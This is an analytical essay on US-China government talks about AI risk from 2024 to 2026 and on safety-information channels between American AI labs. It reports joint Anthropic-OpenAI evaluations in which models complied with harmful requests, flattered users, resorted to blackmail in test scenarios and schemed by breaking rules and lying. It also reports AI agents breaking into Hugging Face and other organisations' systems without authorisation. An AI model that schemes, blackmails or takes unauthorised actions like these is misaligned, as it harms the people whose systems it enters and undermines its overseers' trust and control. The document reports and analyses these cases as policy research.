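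Relations then got much worse. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China responded with tariffs of 125 per cent. In May, almost exactly a year after the AI meeting in Geneva, the two governments met there again to negotiate a pause in the tariffs. Further rounds of trade talks followed in other European cities over the summer. American and Chinese officials met repeatedly in 2025, but their arguments about AI were mostly about chips and computing power, as Geopolitechs recounts.

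The dispute worsened again in the autumn. China's internet regulator told companies not to buy chips from Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI processors, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. In October China announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that chipmakers need, and Trump threatened another 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a truce. The United States lowered some tariffs, and China suspended the new rare earth controls for a year.

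The tariff war probably made AI talks harder to arrange, but it does not fully explain the lack of talks, which began earlier and continued for months after the Busan truce. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was still calling for the two governments to revive the dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed on a new one only in May 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems had alarmed officials in both capitals.

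### Why the dialogue lapsed

Export controls are the best-documented source of friction. People who were in Geneva say the Chinese delegation brought them up, China protested against them in its summary, and Xi raised them with Biden in Lima. But the main controls dated from October 2022, so they were already in force when China agreed at Woodside to hold talks. China also agreed to a second round in August 2024, during a visit in which Wang urged Washington to stop suppressing Chinese technology. The controls help explain why the Geneva meeting achieved so little, but not why there was no second one.

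The revival in 2026 supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The two governments agreed to resume talks while still in dispute over chips, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). MLex adds that Beijing had become less anxious for relief from chip controls because it was moving towards self-sufficiency. The controls may therefore have been a bigger obstacle in 2024 than in 2026.

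The claim that the two delegations were mismatched rests on conflicting accounts. Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) both say that the United States sent technical experts while China sent foreign-policy officials. Asia Society, however, argues that the channel failed primarily because generalists staffed it, and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva". The official lists name agencies and leaders rather than everyone in the room, so they do not resolve the disagreement. But the Chinese delegation included the internet regulator and the ministries responsible for science and industry, so its members were not all diplomats.

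Whoever is right about the staffing, it better explains a poor conversation than the lack of a second meeting. A government unhappy with the other side's delegates can ask for different ones next time. Nothing that Sullivan or the Chinese ministry said in August 2024 suggests that either side was holding back because of who had attended in May. Asia Society's argument better explains why the channel was fragile. No agency on either side had both the technical knowledge and the authority to keep it going when the political leadership changed.

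The lack of an agreed task probably mattered more. Sullivan writes that the Geneva delegations identified areas of risk that needed further work, but neither government's summary named them or assigned anyone to work on them. Other subjects from Woodside came with specific tasks. By November 2024 China had placed controls on 55 synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and the militaries had held several kinds of meeting. The Lima statement also moved forward because negotiators had a specific sentence to agree on. An AI meeting with no report to review and no decision to make was easy to postpone without many people noticing.

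But the two sides may have failed to agree on a task because neither cared enough about the talks to find one. The comparison with drugs and military contacts doesn't rule this out, because both had a longer history and more officials working on them.

The American election is the best-supported reason for the lack of talks in 2025. Other accounts support Sullivan's claim that his successors dropped a promising start, though he has an obvious interest in making it. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about the dialogue. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, said that formal talks with China on governing AI had "almost no support" among American policymakers, who thought the United States had to win a race. It is less clear how hard Beijing pressed for a second round in 2025, so Washington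 may not be solely responsible.

The election explains less about the autumn of 2024. Biden's officials still had almost five months in office after the Beijing meeting, and used some of that time to arrange the commanders' call and finish the Lima statement. Chinese officials may have preferred to wait and see who won, and the phrase "at an appropriate time" would have let them do so without refusing. The phrase would equally have suited an American team with other priorities. Neither Sullivan's later accounts nor the ministry's announcement explains why no date was set in those months.

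## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

In 2026 Scott Bessent of the United States and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, took charge of the new AI talks. Both were already negotiating over tariffs, so they had to keep meeting whether or not they had much to say about AI. Nobody in the 2024 Geneva dialogue had a separate negotiation that required them to keep meeting. But the arrangement also ties the AI talks to the trade truce, which runs only until 10 January 2027.

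### From Beijing to Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Accounts differ on how much they settled. The White House said in September that the two countries had "established" the dialogue during Xi's visit to Washington, which suggests that the May meeting produced little more than an intention. China's commerce ministry counts a session in September as the first, while Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* dates the first talks to November. These differences are partly a matter of wording, but they make it hard to tell which meetings were rounds of the dialogue.

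In July, former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow. In 2024, Tong Zhao had said something similar about China's motives. Governments that hope to learn each other's weak points have a reason to keep attending the talks, but also a reason to say little in them.

Bessent and He met in New York on Sunday 20 September and discussed a channel for concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The meeting was also the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)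 described the exchanges on AI as part of those consultations.

Xi then went to Washington for a three-day summit. On 26 September the two governments announced they would set up the incident channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They promised another exchange on AI by November. Analysts reported no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups might help stop disputes from escalating.

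The two governments published similar terms under different names. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The difference has had no practical effect so far, because the officials know what they are discussing, but it could matter once they write rules for the channel. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a lawyer who took the word literally could argue that the agreement did not cover an ordinary hacking agent.

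Washington and Beijing also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the talks an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing it. The two governments can probably leave this disagreement unresolved while they discuss only accidents, but it would be harder to avoid if they began to discuss rules for developers.

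### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November at a dinner held in New York by the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide. Xie Feng, China's ambassador, told the same audience that both countries should face their difficulties without losing the courage to go on, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

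Two days later a China Daily editorial supported the talks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Chinese officials had made the same complaint in Geneva, but this time it did not dominate the talks, at least in public.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The Chinese account of his remarks on AI did not mention military operations.

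Neither government put the military understanding in writing, and the account of it comes from an interview Bessent gave CNBC the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover an officer's choice of a single target, while the second might leave that choice to a machine as long as a person had approved the operation.

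TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He said commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. A person who approves every recommendation within seconds may not be exercising much control, even though they are "involved" in the decision.

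The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the Lima statement, but the only source for the military part of the Shenzhen understanding is one American official's account.

### The round due in November

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, which gave 27 November as the date of the next AI session, also reported that the two teams had been settling its agenda and participants in person and online. On 24 November, the Chinese news site Caixin still said the next dialogue was due that month. Neither government is known to have called off the session or to have confirmed afterwards that it took place.

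Officials may have met without saying so publicly. The two governments may instead have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and VOA had expected the next round around or during the APEC summit. If they did count it, the governments kept their promise without their technical staff meeting.

If there was no separate session, officials have held only one round of the new dialogue, as part of a trade negotiation. A delay of a few weeks would not mean the dialogue has lapsed. But the fact that nobody has cancelled it is not very reassuring, because the second round of the Geneva talks never happened even though nobody refused it.

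Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Neither government is known to have announced an AI agenda for that meeting. The G20 is unlikely to produce an agreement because, Stan reports, the United States has asked it not to govern AI. The presidents could still settle who will run the incident line in a private meeting there.

### The chip rule of 16 November

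Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in data centres outside China. US controls already limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, but the companies had still been able to rent computing power abroad. The new rule also increased scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The article adds that the rule's effect will depend on how thoroughly the United States enforces it. Chinese companies could still legally buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, though Bessent said they were ordering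 few.

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury secretary also leads the AI dialogue for the United States. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

Xi met Trump and asked for more coordination on AI safety, even though the US was trying to slow China's development of AI. China could have responded by refusing to discuss the dangers of AI, but it is not known to have threatened the talks. Trade meetings continued too. American and Chinese officials held their first farm-trade talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). They met under the Board of Trade, which Trump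 and Xi had agreed to create in May.

The incident line did not yet exist in November, so the episode is better evidence about the two governments' intentions than about the channel. A serious dispute over chips did not make either government renounce its plan to build the line.

### The Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. The New York Times had reported that he had an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless" and "a smear". Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that the relationship had compromised company secrets or national security.

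Huang had attended both of the presidents' earlier summits that year, but Bessent said the scandal did not come up in Shenzhen, and Trump played down the allegations. Trump then lobbied Nvidia to take Huang back, and the company reinstated him on 23 November. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had predicted that the scandal would neither dominate the agenda nor damage relations between the two leaders.

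This episode was a mild test of the AI channel because nobody is known to have accused any official working on the dialogue, and Huang was back in his job within weeks. A charge that an American negotiator had passed secrets to a Chinese counterpart would do much more harm, because every later meeting between the two teams would look suspicious.

The Nvidia affair probably mattered more through its effect on policy. Hindustan Times reports that the affair and the Republican Party's defeat in the midterm elections strengthened calls in Washington for tougher measures against China. The new chip restrictions followed, so the two events were connected, and we should not count them as independent shocks that the dialogue survived.

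### China's threat and the minerals reprieve

China could have carried out its threat of countermeasures without announcing any new restriction, by letting the suspension of an earlier export ban expire. In December 2024 it had retaliated against American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. Beijing suspended that ban in November 2025 as part of the trade truce, and the suspension was due to expire on 27 November 2026, the date set for the AI session.

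On 24 November China's commerce ministry extended the suspension of its ban on minerals for the US until 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Shortly afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced it would buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped fulfil a pledge from the May summit.

The decision came a day after Huang's reinstatement, but one didn't necessarily cause the other. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, thinks China probably planned the extension earlier and may have announced it ahead of the deadline as a message to Trump. He said Trump's support for Huang reassured Beijing, because Huang favours selling chips to China.

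The extension is mainly evidence that Beijing wanted to preserve the trade truce, but it also suggests why China left the AI talks alone. A minerals ban hurts American manufacturers, whereas cancelling a meeting about AI in November would have hurt almost nobody. If linkage explains China's choice, the dialogue may have been safe because Washington did not yet value it much.

### Why the two governments kept talking

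The only design feature that may have helped the plan for an AI incident line survive was its place inside the trade talks. Bessent and He could not easily stop discussing AI without disturbing a relationship they needed for the truce. A well-designed channel might also survive a dispute because its staff have standing orders to answer, or because each side knows exactly when it must call. The incident line had no publicly known arrangements like these in November, so they cannot explain why the plan survived.

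Zhao Minghao, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, said China was preserving the truce and keeping the dispute over AI chips separate from it. He added that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington's next restriction goes further. The AI dialogue seems to have benefited from this separation because the two governments run it alongside the truce. It would have been more exposed to the dispute if they had assigned it to the officials who argue about chip controls.

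Other observers give more weight to the two presidents. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further controls. She argued that Beijing blamed the latest restrictions on divisions within the American government, and so had a reason to protect its relationship with the president.

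Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, made a similar distinction. He said Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. The distinction lets China protest against a rule without accusing Trump of breaking his word. But the explanation is awkward when the rule came partly from Bessent's own department. Bessent had also publicly faulted the Commerce Department for failing to blacklist a company with links to the businesswoman in the Nvidia affair. Although he had the most reason of any official to protect the dialogue, he did not consistently oppose tougher controls.

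Xi has his own reasons for wanting calm. He is preparing for a Communist Party congress in 2027, where observers expect him to win a fourth term, and he is still purging senior officials. Wu Xinbo, who heads the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University, told Global Times that the midterm defeat had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was more sceptical, saying that Shenzhen was the friendliest meeting of the year between Trump and Xi but would not change America's choice to compete with China.

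The truce and the leaders' interest in preserving it seem to explain the continuity better than the channel's design does. The truce's effect is harder to separate from that of the leaders' rapport, because the same two presidents are responsible for both. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has only about two years left in office.

The first months of 2027 may help distinguish between these explanations. The trade truce expires on 10 January and the minerals suspension on 27 January. A new Congress also takes office in January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group says Democrats are signalling that they will press for strict controls on advanced chips. A US investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity could lead to more tariffs. If the truce collapses but officials still meet about AI, the dialogue has support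 of its own, whereas if the meetings stop too, the truce was probably sustaining them.

No military crisis has tested the dialogue or the incident channel. The November disputes concerned trade, technology and an alleged spy, and the two militaries held scheduled talks on safety at sea in the same week as the presidents' meeting. Taiwan, over which China cut military contacts in 2022, came up in Shenzhen. According to Global Times, Xi urged the United States to avoid major disruptions to the relationship, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. A fatal collision near Taiwan would put far more pressure on both leaders to stop talking, and public anger would make it harder for their friendship to keep the talks going.

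### What a working channel needs

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that accidentally breaks into a Chinese electricity supplier's network, and equipment begins to fail. Chinese officials can trace the intrusion to the United States but cannot tell whether it is an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. Such an intrusion is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

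The American government first has to know what happened, so Paul Triolo puts domestic reporting first. Without a duty to report, the company might spend days investigating or consulting its lawyers, and Washington could learn about the intrusion from Beijing. Trump has sent mixed signals about such rules. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, but after Shenzhen he said both he and Xi wanted regulation, according to Mint.

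Someone then has to decide whether the event is serious enough to report to the other government. The two sides have described the threshold only loosely. The American proposal in September concerned threats to national security, while Bessent later spoke of "serious incidents". Stephen Wu, who runs the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The electricity case would probably qualify under any sensible definition. An agent that entered the same network and changed nothing might not qualify, though the Chinese could be just as alarmed when they found it.

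A threshold based on national security could also slow notification, because once officials decide that an event threatens national security, they may classify the details and then need permission to share them with China. A threshold based on observable effects, such as interrupted power or unauthorised access to a hospital, would be easier to apply quickly.

The message then has to reach people who understand it. The technical staff Triolo has in mind could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. In the electricity case, they would have to establish whether the agent was still running and tell the supplier how to shut it out. Bessent and He can get a reluctant agency to cooperate, but technical staff should examine the server logs. The two teams would also need to practise together so that they discover before an incident whether they use the same word for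 different things.

To show that the intrusion was an accident, the Americans would have to reveal something about how it happened, which might expose a weakness in the company's security or an ability of its model that China did not know about. The Chinese would face the same problem in describing which parts of their grid the agent had reached. Triolo expects an incident channel to remain useful in tense periods, but he says whether it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The two sides could limit the first message to a few facts, such as the time of the incident, the system affected and whether the agent is still active, and leave the harder questions for later.

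The former officials' argument for the talks creates a problem, because if Washington values the channel as a source of intelligence about China's vulnerabilities, Chinese officials have good reason to withhold the details that would make a warning useful. A formal promise by both sides not to exploit what they learn would help a little, but neither could easily check that the other had kept it.

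Technical staff should handle most incidents, but some must go to national leaders. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving the systems that control nuclear weapons, or other infrastructure of comparable importance. The channel therefore needs a rule for when staff must alert a president immediately, and someone with the authority to do it. It also needs a connection to the military crisis lines. If the agent had entered an air-defence network as well as the electricity supplier, Chinese commanders might call the Pentagon while the AI staff called their own counterparts, and conflicting American answers would make a truthful account of an accident look false.

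### What the two sides could do next

Sisson did not expect a major breakthrough in November, but thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed starting with a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. He called this "the low-hanging fruit". Such a conversation would need no inspections or exchange of secrets. It could also help officials judge which incidents to report, because they would know what worries the other government.

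Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wanted the governments to also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That might prevent some accidents that the governments could only report to each other over a warning line. It would also bring the talks much closer to regulation, on which Kratsios and the Chinese foreign ministry disagree. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release is a more cautious step in the same direction.

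He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the two countries had to manage their differences over the chip rule to keep relations from deteriorating, and that the United States should take concrete steps to undo the harm it had done. If Beijing made such steps a condition for the AI talks, the American officials who wrote the rule would be unlikely to agree.

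American willingness to talk may also depend on who is ahead in AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve the talks, though he considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations agrees that the United States is ahead, but says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. If Chan is right about Trump, a Chinese breakthrough could threaten the talks even if relations were otherwise calm.

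## Safety channels among American AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, researchers and government contracts, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Few voters care whether the companies' chief executives talk to each other, so safety channels between the labs face less political pressure than talks between governments. Company lawyers are much more concerned about these channels, because competition law limits what rivals may tell each other and a frank warning about a model can reveal trade secrets.

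Since the joint tests and the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement of 2025, the companies have been through a commercial dispute, a political fight over military work, and several incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

### The joint evaluation

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) described its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

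The testers used each company's API, the service through which outside programmers send requests to a model. According to the companies' own reports, they tested models that were already on sale, and each company relaxed some of the filters that run separately from its models and would have blocked the tests. An article on the news site iAfrica, *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, makes a larger claim, that the companies gave each other versions of their models with fewer built-in safeguards. Access was slightly unequal. Anthropic could not run tests that depended on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's report quotes passages of Opus 4's reasoning.

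Anthropic did most of its testing with an automated auditor, a version of Claude that invented situations, played the user and held thousands of conversations with each company's models. Another copy of Claude scored the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with plainly harmful requests, including ones about illegal drugs and terrorist attacks, and asking directly was usually enough. The reasoning model o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models on most of these tests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

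Bowman and colleagues also used fictional scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail. In these, o3 used blackmail in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent. The researchers had to change the scenarios for these two models, so their results can't be compared directly with the others'. They found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", but saw worrying behaviour from all of them in simulations.

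In OpenAI's tests, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all achieved perfect scores at keeping a password secret from a persistent user. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions. The OpenAI reasoning models answered far more often, and so gave more correct answers but also more false ones.

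OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, on 13 scenarios in which a model could gain by breaking a rule and lying about it. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rates of such scheming, and the two companies' models had almost the same rate overall.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned against using the results to rank their models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6 per cent of Anthropic's transcripts, almost certainly because Anthropic had built its test setup for Claude. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios using its own smaller models. Each company therefore learned about faults in its tests that it could hardly have found by testing only its own models.

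The exercise posed little risk to either company. OpenAI had replaced its tested models with GPT-5 before the reports came out, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1. If the exercise had covered unreleased models, each company would have learned about its rival's next product and perhaps found a reason to delay it.

### Plans for another round

Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, hoped joint testing would become a "regular practice", according to the iAfrica article. In his team's report, however, Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain "a small part" of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organising and require testers to work with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use might help more people with less effort.

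No second round of results has appeared, but OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed further testing. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported talks on a new agreement. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the agreement would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models, on condition that neither kept the other's data.

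Reports differ on whether the talks were continuing. Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* said they were. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had quietly dropped the deal after reaching the contracts stage. Ehsan's version fits better with the original report in The Information, which said the companies "neared" a deal and presented it as an idea from the recent past. If Ehsan is right, the companies came close to turning their joint evaluation into a standing channel, but it remains a single event.

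### The Frontier Model Forum

Leading AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to create a secure way of sharing information about AI risks. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share this information.

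The agreement lets members share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as a group trying to break into AI models; and "capabilities of concern", meaning model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks without human help.

Before the 2025 agreement, the Forum helped Anthropic and OpenAI notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published research on jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. The agreement added legal protections and a confidential system for exchanging material.

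It also restricts how recipients may use what they learn. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, which must all serve safety or security and include improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. A company that hears about a dangerous capability in a rival's model may therefore test its own models for it, but may not use the information to build a better product. This would be hard to enforce, because engineers who learn that something is possible cannot forget it when they return to their ordinary work.

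Competition law is a further limit, because it bars companies that sell rival products from agreeing on prices or holding back output together. A lab can warn a rival about a jailbreak without agreeing to delay a product, but a conversation about a dangerous flaw can easily turn into one about whether everyone should postpone a release. In June 2026 the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that companies needed clear guidance on what they could share under competition and export control law. He also asked for clarity about when information that companies volunteer to the government might become public (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He made these requests 15 months after the agreement, which suggests that legal doubts were still holding back some exchanges.

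Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had used the channel to exchange collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The update also announced a plan to pilot sharing with companies outside the Forum. In May the Forum still described this expansion as work in progress.

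Outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works. A commenter on an online forum pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the agreement's full text is not public, so outsiders can't check whether or how members enforce it. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. That is plausible, but the Forum runs the scheme, and it does not report in its updates how many warnings members sent or how quickly.

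### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

In early August 2025, after the joint tests but before the companies published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It accused OpenAI's technical staff of using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service", according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*. Those terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models.

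OpenAI replied that comparing its models with a rival's was standard practice and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, which quotes Wired's original report. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for safety evaluations and for benchmarking, which means measuring models against each other.

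This exception is hard to apply because the same test can serve both safety and competition. OpenAI had compared the models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. A company that finds its rival's model handles a conversation about self-harm better may use the result to improve its own model.

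The joint evaluation survived this dispute, and both companies published as planned about four weeks later. But the dispute did not test their cooperation much, because the evaluations were finished and each company only had to release a report it had already written. Anthropic's promise to preserve safety access would be better evidence if OpenAI had visibly used that access afterwards.

OpenAI probably valued Anthropic's coding tools more than safety testing, so Anthropic could put more pressure on it by cutting off the tools. Linkage therefore doesn't necessarily predict that Anthropic would withhold safety testing as a punishment. Anthropic also had a specific complaint about the coding tools that was unrelated to safety testing. The condition in the later talks that neither company keep the other's data would have partly addressed this complaint, because Anthropic was worried about what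 a tester might do with Claude's answers.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the US Defense Department to develop AI for government use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted that the agreement allow any lawful use. At the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

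The dispute could easily have ended cooperation between the two companies. OpenAI had won government business just as the government was punishing Anthropic. Anyone at Anthropic who wanted to share a sensitive finding with OpenAI might have had to explain why.

Both companies nevertheless stayed in the Forum. Its May brief lists them among the companies taking part in the sharing, and Meserole told Congress in June that every member was still party to the agreement. The channel therefore still existed, and the Forum's favourable account of its first year suggests that members were using it. None of this shows whether Anthropic and OpenAI shared as much with each other as before. Four other companies belong to the Forum, so the sharing could have appeared to work well even if those two had nearly stopped talking.

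The Forum's structure may have helped, because Anthropic could keep sending warnings to an industry body without making a public gesture towards OpenAI. Leaving would also have cut it off from Google, Microsoft and the other members. A bilateral exercise like the one in 2025 would have required the two companies to announce that they were working together.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

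Hugging Face therefore told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. An agreement to share warnings could not have helped during those four days, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report. A company can only warn others if it notices what its own systems are doing. Hugging Face was also not a member of the Forum, so even a prompt warning through that channel would not have reached it.

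On 30 July, ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so up to about three months may have passed between a break-in and the public announcement. Anthropic may have told the affected organisations earlier. A developer may have good reasons to warn a victim privately first, since publicity can attract other attackers.

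The Hugging Face case set off a series of similar admissions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Public disclosure seems to have worked as an informal channel, since news of one company's accident gives its rivals a reason to check their own records. Unlike private notification, it also reaches victims, regulators and small developers that don't belong to any industry body. But a company's published account of its failures can be used in lawsuits against it.

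### Testing stops and contact grows

After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside groups from running cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models and briefly paused its in-house tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The word "briefly" suggests that in-house testing resumed sooner than outside testing.

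The incidents had happened during safety tests, so stopping the tests was sensible, but it also reduced what outsiders could learn about Anthropic's newest models just as public concern was growing. In most theories of channels between rivals, a shock makes contact politically awkward. Anthropic suspended outside testing because the testing itself had become dangerous, whereas a warning line between governments would not normally be dangerous to use.

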